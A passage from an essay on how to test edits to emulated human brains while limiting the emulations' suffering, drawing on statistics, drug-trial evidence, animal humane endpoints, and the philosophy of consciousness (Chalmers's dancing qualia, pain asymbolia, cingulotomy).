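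A simplified model shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the circuit's activity, *s* its input from the senses, *w* the strength with which the circuit excites itself, and *f* the strength of the rest of the brain's reply, which is negative if the reply inhibits the circuit. Then

*r* = *s* + *wr* + *fr*, so *r* = *s* / (1 − *w* − *f*).

Suppose an edit raises *w* from 0.5 to 0.6. In the whole brain, the reply *fr* changes with *r*, but a replay holds the reply at its recorded value, so activity rises by a factor of (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.6) = 1.25 whatever the value of *f*.

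| Reply from the rest of the brain | Rise in activity, whole brain | Rise in activity, replay |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibits (*f* = −0.5) | 11% | 25% |
| None (*f* = 0) | 25% | 25% |
| Excites (*f* = 0.25) | 67% | 25% |
| Excites strongly (*f* = 0.4) | No limit | 25% |

The replay can't distinguish an edit that the rest of the brain would restrain from one that would send the whole brain into runaway activity. It can also raise a false alarm. If the edit raises *w* from 0.95 to 1.05, activity in the replay grows without limit, but in the whole brain, inhibitory feedback of −0.5 would hold the rise to 22 percent. In Pearl's terms, a replay measures a natural direct effect. It misses any harm the edit would cause by changing mood, because the recorded mood comes from the unedited brain.

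Real brains depend heavily on such replies. Stimulating the deep layers of a mouse's cortex produces a late electrical response that is closely related to bursts of activity in the thalamus. According to a review published with *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, this relationship is strongest in quiet waking and absent under anaesthesia. A replay of the cortex would also lose this relationship unless the thalamus was running too. Similarly, *Simulating Cortical Feedback Modulation as Changes in Excitation and Inhibition in a Cortical Circuit Model* concerns experiments in which signals from the motor cortex made the sensory cortex respond more reliably and with more precise timing.

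Operators could let more regions respond, starting with those most closely connected to the edited circuit. Each added region would make the test more realistic but also bring the running part closer to a whole mind.

### Whether a part can suffer

Ethicists already debate whether brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells, could be conscious. Scientists can also join organoids into assembloids, for example by connecting brain tissue to light-sensitive tissue like that of the eye. In *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, McKeown (2023) argues that assembloids are likely to become conscious eventually, because researchers get better models of disease by copying more of the system a treatment acts on. The features that make part of an emulated brain informative may therefore also make it able to suffer.

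To stay safely below the point at which suffering starts, researchers would have to know where that point is, and finding it would require making tissue that can suffer, which is what they hope to avoid. Signs of stress are not a reliable alternative. McKeown holds that stress responses mean little in tissue that lacks the senses and body through which an animal meets a threat. An isolated emotional circuit that showed a pattern typical of fear might be afraid, or it might produce the pattern without feeling anything.

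McKeown concludes that organoid research should continue despite the risk, because it could relieve serious human disease, and accepts that this puts human welfare first. The argument is harder to apply to an edited circuit, because the circuit comes from a human mind and the edit may be for healthy people who would like a better memory. However, operators have some choice over which parts they run. Running a few thousand neurons from the visual cortex is safer than running a complete circuit for pain or fear, though nobody can say how much safer.

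### Predicting an edit's effects from the stored structure

Operators might not need to run an edited emulation at all if they could work out the edit's effects from the stored wiring and parameters. For example, the circuit's equation shows that activity will grow without limit if *w* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4. Operators could also search the stored structure for simple faults, such as a receptor density outside the range found in healthy people or a connection that the edit removed by mistake.

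This fails for mood because *f* stands for the responses of billions of neurons, and it changes with waking, sleep and experience. Existing models can predict how a fruit fly's feeding circuit responds, but predicting whether a person will feel hopeless in three weeks is far harder. If the prediction treats the rest of the mind as fixed, it misses how the rest would respond, just as a replay does. It also leaves out whatever the variant would have done next, such as quarrelling with a friend and brooding over it. A prediction that included all of this would have to follow the whole mind through time, and might itself be a mind.

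### Screening before a waking run

These methods are best used before any variant wakes, and only to reject edits that cause large faults, such as seizures or runaway activity. A team should not use them to rank the remaining edits by small differences, because anaesthesia and replays can change even the direction of an effect.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 candidate edits cause gross failures and another 200 lower mood without any gross fault. The screen catches 80 percent of the gross failures and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the other edits. That leaves 690 edits for waking runs, including 60 gross failures. The screen spares 240 variants from waking into confusion or seizures, but it also rejects 70 edits with no gross fault, which the team could retest by another method.

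But 180 of the 690 edits that pass the screen lower mood. That is 26 percent, compared with 20 percent of the original thousand, because the screen removed a larger share of the other edits. Passing the screen is therefore no evidence that an edit does not lower mood, so the team should watch for low mood in the first waking runs as closely as if it had done no screening.

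## Shorter runs and stopping rules

An edit that passes every test under anaesthesia must still be tested in a waking variant. Operators can limit suffering at this stage by planning a short run, or by planning a long one and stopping it if the variant becomes distressed. Short runs miss effects that develop slowly in any variant. Stopping on distress removes the variants that the edit hurts most, so the remaining ones make the edit look less harmful than it is.

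Slowing or pausing a run does nothing for the variant. At a tenth of normal speed it lives through the same moments in the same order, and while it is off it lives through none. A pause can still help the operators, who could halt a variant whose mood was sinking, study its records for a week and then decide whether to go on. If a run is sped up to 100 times normal speed, the variant lives through two years in about a week, and a technician who checked on it once a day would leave it alone for 100 days of simulated time. Any stopping rule therefore has to count simulated time, and software has to apply it.

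### Gambling under Parkinson's drugs

Some medical treatments have changed people's moods or values in ways that trials missed. The best-documented case involves dopamine agonists, which treat Parkinson's disease by acting directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, behaviours known as impulse control disorders. The drugs improve movement but also change what these patients want, much as an edit might improve a variant's memory and change its values.

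*Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie, 2013) reports that the trials that brought the agonists ropinirole and pramipexole into wide use ended by 2000. Those trials picked up sudden sleep, swollen limbs and hallucinations, but doctors began to report compulsive gambling only at about the time the trials finished. One trial followed patients for four years, so short follow-up can't fully explain the late reports. Lengthening a run won't reveal a change if nobody asks about it, and Claassen and colleagues interview the patient's spouse as well as the patient because patients may be unaware of the change or unwilling to describe it.

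In a 2010 survey described in NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders in patients with Parkinson disease*, Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients about these disorders. The patients were picked at random from clinics in the United States and Canada, and all had taken Parkinson's drugs for at least a year. About 17 percent of those on a dopamine agonist had at least one of four disorders, compared with 7 percent of the others.

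*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. A specialist interviewed them every year, so the study could track when the disorders began, which a one-time survey can't do. Among the 306 patients who had no disorder at the start, an estimated 46 percent developed one within five years. The figure was 51.5 percent for patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12.4 percent for those who never had. Nobody assigned the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the risk rose with both the dose and the length of treatment, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the agonist, so the drug is the likely cause.

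Many cases are also temporary. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* (Barone, Antonini and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in an Italian cohort, 13.7 percent of initially unaffected patients had developed a disorder after one year and 20.6 percent within two. About as many patients recovered each year as fell ill, so the share affected stayed between 26.5 and 29.3 percent at every visit. Barone and colleagues warn that they will have missed anyone who developed a disorder and recovered between annual visits. A team that checked its variants only at the end of a run would likewise miss disorders that had already resolved.

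Unedited copies are also important here, for comparison. Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2023) report in *Assessing impulse control behaviors in early Parkinson's disease* that 20.7 percent of 401 untreated patients already showed some impulsive behaviour, as did 19.5 percent of 185 healthy people. Without those figures, a doctor might blame a drug for behaviour that was present before treatment.

Trials of new agonists are still much shorter than the time these disorders can take to appear. The FDA approved one agonist, tavapadon, in September 2026 after a main trial that lasted 27 weeks (Ciccone, 2026, *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease*). If tavapadon carried the same risk as the agonists in Corvol's cohort, and cases arose at a steady rate, about 7 percent of patients would develop a disorder in 27 weeks and 51.5 percent in five years. The risk could be lower, since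 tavapadon acts on different dopamine receptors from the older agonists, but its label carries the same warning about gambling and shopping. An extension study has followed patients for 85 weeks, but it has no control group, and the figures released so far cover only people who stayed on the drug. In one of the earlier trials, 24 percent of patients on tavapadon quit because of side effects, compared with 4 percent on placebo.

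### Depression under rimonabant and after brain surgery

Rimonabant, a weight-loss drug that blocks a cannabinoid receptor in the brain, harmed mood too rarely for single trials to prove it. NEJM Clinician describes four trials by its manufacturer, which lasted 6 to 12 months. In each, more patients quit because of depressive symptoms on rimonabant than on placebo, but the difference was significant only when researchers pooled all 4,105 patients. On rimonabant, 3.0 percent had quit because of depressed mood, and the odds of quitting for that reason were 2.5 times those on placebo, even though the trials had excluded people who were already depressed.

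With rates this low, a trial needs about 1,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A 12-week trial of rimonabant for alcohol dependence had 260 people in total. According to *Off-label and investigational drugs in the treatment of alcohol use disorder*, the trial reported that patients tolerated the drug well, with depression-related events in 3.8 percent of the drug group and 1.6 percent of the placebo group. The ratio is close to the one in the pooled analysis, but these percentages represent roughly five people in the drug group and two in the placebo group.

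The European Commission approved rimonabant in June 2006, and the drug was on sale in 56 countries by 2008, as *Neutral CB1 Receptor Antagonists as Pharmacotherapies for Substance Use Disorders* reports. The same review reports depression or other mood changes in up to 10 percent of trial subjects, so counting only those who quit had left out many of the milder cases. European regulators withdrew the drug in January 2009, according to *A Systematic Review of the European Rapid Alert System for Food*. *Therapeutically relevant rimonabant exposure drives epigenetic remodeling in neuronal cells*, a 2026 paper, notes that psychiatric side effects often come to light only in the last large trials before approval, or after a drug is on the market.

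Deep brain stimulation is closer to an edit, because it changes one circuit directly. Surgeons implant electrodes, often in the subthalamic nucleus, and a pulse generator stimulates it continuously to relieve Parkinson's symptoms. Thobois, Ardouin and colleagues (2010), in *Non-motor dopamine withdrawal syndrome after surgery for Parkinson's disease*, assessed 63 patients every month for a year after this operation. Apathy appeared in 34 of them, after an average of 4.7 months, and depression in 17, after an average of 5.7 months. A three-month trial would have missed most of these cases. The stimulation may not have caused them, however, because doctors also cut the patients' dopamine drugs by 82 percent after surgery, and Thobois and colleagues attribute the apathy mainly to that cut. If an editor changed two things at once and a variant's mood fell months later, it would be just as hard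 to tell which change was responsible.

### How much a short run misses

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose some fraction of edited variants will eventually become depressed, and that their onset times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months. In such a distribution, a susceptible variant that is still well has the same chance of falling ill in any month. A run of *t* months then catches a fraction

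1 − e^(−*t*/24)

of eventual cases. For a three-month run this is about 12 percent. The last column of the table adds a delay, so that nothing can appear before month 6 and the same distribution applies from then on.

| Length of run | Cases caught, no delay | Cases caught, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12% | 0% |
| 6 months | 22% | 0% |
| 12 months | 39% | 22% |
| 24 months | 63% | 53% |
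| 55 months | 90% | 87% |

Without a delay, more copies can make up for shorter runs. If the edit will eventually depress 10 percent of variants, 300 three-month runs should produce about 3.5 cases, with a 3 percent chance of producing none. With the delay, no number of three-month runs would produce a case.

Nobody knows which column an edit would resemble. Barone and colleagues cite a cohort of people with early Parkinson's in which 8, 18 and 25 percent had developed impulse control symptoms after one, two and three years, a nearly steady rate. But the patients were untreated when they entered the cohort, so some of the time before symptoms appeared was probably spent waiting for treatment to begin. The apathy after brain surgery looks more like a delayed effect. A delay is also plausible whenever an edit causes harm by changing a person's life, for instance by making them slightly colder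 to their friends, who take a year to drift away.

A test can find no cases of harm even when the edit would harm many people. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero cases in 300 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, an edit adopted by 100,000 people could harm 1,000 of them.

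That limit applies only to harms that appear during the run. If 12 percent of eventual cases appear within three months, zero cases in 300 three-month runs is compatible with an eventual rate of about 8.5 percent. If no cases can appear before month 6, the same result puts no limit on the eventual rate.

The rule also holds only if the runs are a representative sample of the people who will get the edit. Claassen and colleagues ask why certain patients seem uniquely vulnerable to agonists, and vulnerability to an edit might similarly vary between brains. If one person in ten is susceptible and a team makes all 300 variants from a single brain, there is a 90 percent chance that the person it picked isn't susceptible, in which case it would see no cases however many copies it made. Using copies of one person makes comparisons more sensitive, but detecting a rare harm requires copies of many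 people.

Some harms are so rare that detecting them takes thousands of subjects. Voon, Krack and colleagues (2008), in *A multicentre study on suicide outcomes following subthalamic stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, gathered records of 5,311 patients who had received deep brain stimulation. Of these, 24 (0.45 percent) had died by suicide, and the rate was highest in the first year after surgery. In a trial that gave 250 people the operation, investigators would expect about one such death and could not distinguish it from chance.

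### What stopping a test early does to its estimate

A team might stop every run in a test at once when the results look bad enough. This spares the remaining variants but tends to make the effect look larger than it is. Early estimates rest on little data and vary widely, so a rule that stops the test at an extreme result will often stop it on a chance fluctuation.

Suppose an edit lowers mood by 0.5 points. Halfway through the test, the estimate has a standard error of 0.25, and the team stops if the measured fall is more than 0.7. About 21 percent of such tests stop early, and their average measured fall is 0.84. The tests that finish have an average measured fall of 0.45, slightly below the true value, because the tests with the largest measured falls in the first half were stopped.

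Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) looked for this bias in medicine in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but did not stop early. Relative risk, the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others, which made the treatments look more effective. If completed trials showed that a treatment cut deaths by 20 percent, a stopped trial would typically have shown a cut of 43 percent. The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other events, and it appeared whether or not the trial had a formal stopping rule.

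Several statisticians, including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, replied in the same journal that this comparison overstates the bias. Completed trials tend to underestimate the effect, as with the 0.45 in the invented test, so comparing them with stopped trials adds the two errors together. Pooling both kinds corrects this. In the invented test, weighting each result by its amount of data gives an average of 0.50, the true figure. This works well for someone reviewing many trials, but a team with a single stopped test has nothing to pool it with and should assume that its estimate is probably too large.

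An exaggerated harm may not matter much if the team only wants to know whether to reject the edit, but it matters more if the team is weighing the decline in mood against the gain in memory. Stopping early because an edit looks harmless is more dangerous than stopping early because it looks harmful. It favours tests in which the harm happened not to show, and it leaves no time for slow effects to appear.

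Looking at the results repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If a team checks five times at even intervals and stops whenever *p* is below 0.05, an edit with no effect will appear to have one about 14 percent of the time instead of 5. Group sequential designs fix this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For five looks, Pocock's version requires a *p* below about 0.016 every time. O'Brien and Fleming's version starts at about 0.000005 and relaxes to about 0.04 at the last look. A later method, alpha spending, lets researchers use up the permitted 5 percent gradually, so they don't have to set the dates of the looks in advance.

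O'Brien and Fleming's boundary suits a drug trial that should stop for benefit only on overwhelming evidence. In a test of an edit, it would keep miserable variants running through the early interim analyses. A team could use a looser boundary for harm and accept more false alarms, each of which would lead it to discard a good edit. None of these designs removes the exaggeration in estimates from tests that stop early, but statisticians have several separate corrections for it.

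### Humane endpoints

Animal researchers more often stop one animal at a time. A humane endpoint is a sign, fixed in advance, at which they end an animal's suffering, usually by killing it, even if the experiment is unfinished. *Increased incidence of weight-loss-associated humane endpoints in rats* (Lilova, Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical scheme for rats with brain injuries. Researchers weighed the rats daily for at least three days and weekly after that, and scored their general appearance, fur and movement from 0 to 2. They killed any rat that fell below 80 percent of its pre-surgery weight, and some above that threshold that were losing weight and visibly ill. An emulation's operators would have a gentler option, because they could store the stopped variant and perhaps restart it once they had found a repair.

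Stopping the worst-affected subjects changes who is left to measure. An edit might lower the mood of half the variants from six to two and leave the rest at six, while the team stops any variant that falls below three. The variants still running at the end would all rate their days at six, as the unedited copies do, so the edit would seem harmless. If the team instead carried forward each stopped variant's last rating of just under three, it would find an average fall of about 1.5 points when the true fall is 2. It can avoid both errors by counting how many variants were stopped in each group, which here is half of the edited ones and none of the unedited ones.

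Counting stops works only if the edit causes them. In rat experiments, Lilova and colleagues suspected that a painkiller was causing stops. In 2019 and 2020, their laboratory gave its rats a slow-release form of buprenorphine, the opioid that made sepsis worse in some mice. More rats than expected lost so much weight that researchers had to kill them. On a veterinarian's advice, the laboratory switched to another slow-release formulation in 2021, and the problem eased. The team later found that 17 of 74 rats (23 percent) on the first formulation had reached a weight-related endpoint, compared with 7 of 61 (11 percent) on the second.

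Losses on the first formulation were highest among rats that had both a brain injury and a second procedure, either an implanted pump or an artificial rise in pressure inside the skull. Only 62 to 67 percent of these rats survived to the planned end, compared with all the rats that had only a sham injury (the same surgery without the blow). No such pattern appeared with the second formulation, but only three rats with just a sham injury had received it, so even a gap of the same size would not have been statistically significant.

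This evidence does not show that the painkiller caused the losses. The laboratory used the two formulations in different years and gave the second at a dose 10 percent lower. Chance alone would produce a difference like the one between 17 in 74 and 7 in 61 about one time in ten. The analysis also included no untreated rats, and in the laboratory's earlier work, rats with only a brain injury had kept their weight better on the first formulation than on salt water. The drug may have been harmful only when combined with more surgery.

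A team testing edits should still take seriously the possibility that relief will distort its stopping rule. If a virtual sedative makes variants quiet and slow, and the rule treats quietness as a sign of despair, the team will stop many variants and blame the edit. Relief can also have the opposite effect, because a variant whose sedative keeps it smiling may never trigger a rule based on facial expression, however bad it feels. Giving the same relief to unedited copies would expose the first problem, since those copies would reach the endpoint too, but it would not expose the second.

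### Early signs as stand-ins for later outcomes

A humane endpoint spares the most suffering if it stops a run before the worst suffering begins, so it has to rely on an early sign that predicts it. To validate such a sign, researchers follow subjects to the end without acting on it, then count how often the bad outcome followed the sign and how often it didn't. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 variants will become severely depressed. Two weeks of poor sleep come first in 80 of these, but also occur in 90 of the other 900. A rule that stopped every poor sleeper would spare 80 variants from severe depression, but more than half of the variants it stopped would never have become severely depressed.

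Many signs that differ between groups are much weaker than this. In Barone's cohort, patients who later developed an impulse control disorder started with slightly more depressive symptoms, averaging 10.0 on a standard questionnaire compared with 8.8 for the others. Scores varied so much that, if you picked one patient from each group at random, the one who later developed a disorder would have the higher score only about 55 percent of the time.

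A sign can also predict an outcome well in ordinary subjects but fail once somebody intervenes. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed those beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which published its main results in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but killed patients in another way. Similarly, variants with an edit that deepened sleep could sleep well even as they became depressed. A sign validated on one edit may therefore be useless for predicting the effects of the next.

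A behavioural test that takes minutes might detect a change in values before it leads to ruinous choices. Claassen's group had patients inflate a virtual balloon that earned more money as it grew but could burst. Patients with an active impulse control disorder took more risks on their agonist than after 24 hours without it, when they behaved like patients without the disorder. But these patients already had the disorder, so the experiment doesn't show whether their risk-taking rose before the gambling began or along with it.

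An emulation's complete record would help the team look for early signs of depression. If a variant became depressed in month 20, the team could search its first three months for a pattern that the healthy variants lacked. With billions of neurons to search and only a handful of depressed variants, it would certainly find many such patterns by chance, so it would have to check each one against new cases. Those cases would have to run long enough to become depressed, so early signs can shorten later tests only after some variants have gone through the full course.

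### When a stopped run still answers the question

If a test only measures whether a run crosses a threshold, the team can stop the run at that point without losing data it needs. For example, a team might test whether edited variants are more likely than unedited copies to reach a weekly average mood below three within two years. Once a variant reaches that level, the team has its result, and further suffering would not improve it. Such a test can be small when the effect is large. If 30 percent of edited variants and 5 percent of unedited copies cross the threshold, about 32 runs in each group give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

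The team has to choose the threshold carefully, because ordinary bad days can trigger it. Suppose a healthy copy's daily ratings average six with a standard deviation of 1.5, and each day is independent of the last. A rule that stops a run after any day below three would stop 87 percent of healthy copies within 90 days. Applying the same threshold to weekly averages would stop practically none. Real moods persist from day to day, so weekly averages would vary more than this, but the weekly rule would still stop fewer healthy copies. However, a variant in real distress may wait up to a week before the rule applies.

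If the team stops the run at the threshold, it won't know how much further the variant's mood would have fallen, how the low mood would have affected its judgment, or whether the mood would have lifted without help. A team that needs those answers could give relief at the threshold and let the run continue, although relief changes what the team can learn from then on.

A variant's result is known once it crosses the threshold, even if that happens in week three. Variants that don't cross have to run for the full two years, because one that is still cheerful in week three may cross later.

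## Whether feeling can be removed while its effects remain

Dampening, anaesthesia and early stopping each cost a test some of its information. Better engineering might shrink these losses, but there is a philosophical argument that it could never eliminate them. A perfect mitigation would end a variant's suffering and leave in place everything that the suffering does. The variant would still turn down the risky project, brood about it at night and rate the day at three, but it would not feel bad. The argument that nobody can build such a mitigation goes like this:

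1. A full test of an edit needs every effect that affect has on thought and choice.
2. In an emulation, feeling goes with functional organization, which is the pattern in which the parts of a system act on one another.
3. So a mitigation that keeps all those effects also keeps the suffering.

The claim about functional organization is also the usual reason for thinking that emulations can suffer at all. Rejecting it would leave open the possibility of removing feeling while its effects remain, but may also undermine the reason for thinking that emulations need relief.

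### Effects that a test can do without

Few tests need all the effects of feeling, and a test of memory for digits may need none. A team studying how a variant estimates odds needs to keep mood's effect on those estimates, but it could do without its effect on how the variant talks to strangers, unless those conversations affect later estimates. The team's engineers may remove the effects it doesn't need, and this might also remove some of the suffering.

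The argument also rules out only a mitigation that removes all the suffering and keeps all the effects. One that removed half the suffering and kept nine-tenths of the effects would be consistent with the argument and well worth having.

But a team deciding whether an edit is fit for use needs nearly all of a feeling's effects to remain, because it doesn't know in advance which ones will matter. The effects it needs may also be the ones that make low mood so bad. Hopelessness about the future is much of what makes depression awful, and it is also what a test of judgment most needs to detect.

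### The dancing qualia argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known defence of the link between feeling and organization in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He defines a system's functional organization by its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on inputs. He argues that two systems have the same experiences, whatever they are made of, if their organization matches in enough detail to determine how each would behave. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance.

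One of David Chalmers's thought experiments describes a man, Joe, who has lost most of the feeling of pain but still shows all its effects. Surgeons have replaced half of Joe's neurons with silicon chips that do the same jobs. At a noisy basketball game, he complains of a throbbing headache and does everything that a person with a throbbing headache would do, but his experiences have faded along with his neurons, and he feels only a twinge. Chalmers thinks Joe's experiences could not fade in this way, because Joe would be thinking clearly and yet be wrong about nearly everything he felt.

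Chalmers's stronger argument concerns dancing qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that the principle is false and derives an absurd result.

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of your brain has the same organization as yours but sees blue where you see red.
2. Engineers could turn your brain into the copy in ten steps, replacing a tenth of it each time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so at least one step makes a difference that you would notice if you had both experiences.
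3. Just before that step, the engineers install the next silicon circuit beside the neurons it would replace. They add a switch that decides which of the two controls the rest of your brain.
4. You look at a red apple and they flip the switch. Your experience changes from red towards blue. But the silicon circuit sends out exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent, so you say and think just what you would have said and thought anyway.
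5. They flip the switch back and forth. The colours dance before your eyes, and you notice nothing, though you are paying full attention.

Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to it. The same reasoning applies to a copy that feels nothing, because the switch would then turn agony into numbness and back while you begged throughout for the pain to stop.

Chalmers offers this argument as a reason to find the principle plausible, not as a proof, and he admits some loopholes, including one that matters for emulations that run faster than a brain. A circuit that runs 100 times too fast won't work inside an ordinary brain, so the engineers would have to slow it down before the swap. The argument therefore can't rule out that speed itself changes what an emulation feels, although he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed mattered when nothing else did.

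### Views on which an emulation might feel nothing

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doubts that it is absurd for experience to change without the person noticing. If the signals that reach the front of the brain are exactly the same, introspection gets no information about a change in experience and could easily miss it. Chalmers's paper contains a reply of sorts in noting that the molecules in our brains change all the time. If experience could change without our noticing, our own experiences might be changing that way now.

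Other philosophers deny that the right organization is enough for consciousness. John Searle points out that a system of water pipes could be organized like a brain, and Ned Block makes the same point about the population of China. Both find it incredible that such a system would feel anything. Searle also imagines someone going blind as chips replace their neurons. The person wants to cry out but hears their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers objects that every remaining neuron is doing what it did before, so nothing in the brain could correspond to the new thought "I'm going blind."

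In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively agree with Chalmers that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious. But even Chalmers's principle leaves some room for doubt. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with the possibility that only neurons and similar cells can have the organization that consciousness requires.

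If Searle and Block are right, an emulation may feel nothing, in which case relief and information don't conflict. But rejecting Chalmers's principle does not show that software has no feelings. Feeling might depend partly on organization and partly on hardware. Engineers could then, in theory, relieve a variant perfectly by moving it to different chips, so that it felt Joe's twinge instead of a headache. They could never confirm that they had succeeded, because the variant's complaints, choices and recorded activity would stay the same.

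### The same effects from a different organization

Chalmers argues that the same organization produces the same feelings. Even if he is right, it does not follow that perfect relief is impossible, because that conclusion depends on a different claim, that the same *effects* require the same feelings. Engineers might replace the circuits behind a variant's low mood with a program that worked out what the low mood would have done and sent the result to the rest of the brain. Unless the program had the same organization as the circuits it replaced, Chalmers's principle would not settle whether anything still suffered.

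Someone could close this gap by holding that suffering is whatever plays the role of suffering in a mind. Many philosophers believe something like this, but it is a stronger claim than Chalmers makes.

The gap also narrows as a test requires more of low mood's effects. A program that only had to make a variant more cautious about risky projects could be simple, but one that also had to produce the brooding, the broken sleep and the memory of a bad week would have to do nearly everything that low mood does. The hardest effect to fake is the variant's belief that it feels awful. If the variant sincerely believes this, either it is suffering or it is as wrong about itself as Joe is.

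### Pain asymbolia

Some people seem to feel pain without suffering from it. In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, patients can tell that something is painful but don't mind it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30, starting with a woman whom Schilder and Stengel described in 1928. She could tell sharp from dull all over her body, but she barely reacted when doctors pricked, struck or pinched her, and she also injured herself.

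Berthier and colleagues described six more patients in 1988. They could identify pain, but according to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, they did not pull away from it and reacted with no emotion or the wrong one. They also ignored threatening gestures, and five of the six ignored spoken threats. They seemed unable to learn to protect themselves and did not appear concerned about it. These patients had lost the unpleasantness of pain and many of its effects. A variant with the same condition might rate its days higher, but it could also fail to avoid dangers that an unedited copy would.

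Gerrans (2020), in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience. An Interoceptive Active Inference Account*, argues that patients with pain asymbolia feel pain as happening in their body but not as their own. If so, their brain damage weakens the connection between the pain and the self, rather than removing the unpleasantness from an otherwise normal pain. This would help explain why the patients are indifferent to threats.

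*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man, Roger, in whom a viral infection had destroyed 90 percent of the insula, 99 percent of the anterior cingulate and the whole of the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The standard account, which *Pain Perception and Modulation* repeats, links the unpleasantness of pain to the first two regions, both in the cortex. The researchers put Roger's hand in water at 0 °C four times. He gave a rating of 10 out of 10 three times and 8.7 once. He pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men.

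Roger is one person, and his brain had 27 years to reorganize after the infection. Still, his case is a reason for caution about deleting regions from an emulation because they are active during pain. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that these regions may regulate pain more than they produce it, in which case deleting them could make a variant suffer more. They add that no later study has reproduced asymbolia after damage to the insula, and that the damage in Berthier's patients often extended into neighbouring areas.

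### What cingulotomy patients lose

Surgeons have tried to produce something like asymbolia. In a cingulotomy for chronic pain, they use a heated probe to destroy a small piece of the anterior cingulate on each side of the brain. *The cingulum* (Kollenburg, Arnts and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 studies and found that 99 of 129 patients still benefited after a year or more. Benefit usually meant a drop of at least 30 percent in pain scores or painkiller use. Some patients said the pain was still there but no longer worried them.

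*Alteration of Intention and Self-Initiated Action Associated With Bilateral Anterior Cingulotomy* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 1999) gives the most detailed account of what else changes. The study compared 18 patients, examined at least a year after the operation, with 20 pain patients who had not had it. The surgical patients' average pain rating had fallen from 8.6 to 6.8 out of 10, and their rating of how much pain interfered with their lives had fallen from 9.5 to 4.3. Of these patients, 61 percent said that pain bothered them less.

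The surgical patients did as well as the others on tests of intelligence, memory and language. But they made fewer unprompted remarks during half an hour of an interview, drew fewer designs on a blank sheet in five minutes, and built fewer objects from a construction toy. Their attention was also less steady. A formula using only two measures, the number of unprompted remarks and a score for resisting distraction, correctly classified 92 percent of the 38 people by whether they had had the operation. When the team repeatedly fitted the formula to 37 people and applied it to the one left out, it was right 84 percent of the time.

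After cingulotomy, patients could still do what they were asked to do, but they started fewer things themselves. A team using only intelligence and memory tests would have missed this change, and could miss a similar effect of a new mitigation.

This evidence is open to doubt because patients were not randomly assigned to surgery and the examiners knew who had had it. *Impairments of attention after cingulotomy* (1999) partly answers this by testing 12 patients before the operation and again 3 and 12 months afterwards, and Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues report that these patients declined in similar ways. However, *The cingulum bundle* describes 34 patients tested before and more than a year after surgery who showed no deficits on tests of frontal-lobe function, including tests of fluency. The kind of test may explain the disagreement. In a fluency test, patients produce words on request, whereas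 Cohen's team counted what patients said without being asked anything.

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead too. One team reported that cingulate surgery abolished people's normal adjustment to harder tasks. Van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues (2015) tested people before and after a dummy treatment and concluded that practice alone might account for the change (*Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions*).

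Whether better relief could avoid the loss of initiative depends on what causes that loss. The operation may damage a mechanism for starting actions that lies next to one for distress. More precise changes, which software would allow, could then relieve distress and spare initiative. Or distress may be part of what gets people to act, in which case more precision would not help. *Emotional and Personality Changes Following Cingulotomy* (Cohen, Paul and colleagues, 2001) found that patients also became less tense and less angry, and that tension was correlated with performance on tests of attention and initiative. Either explanation would fit that result.

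### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Bradley and Saad doubted that Emma could function with her pain centre disabled, and they have another reason for caution about such changes. They proposed a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent to keep digital minds from suffering (Saad and Bradley, 2022).

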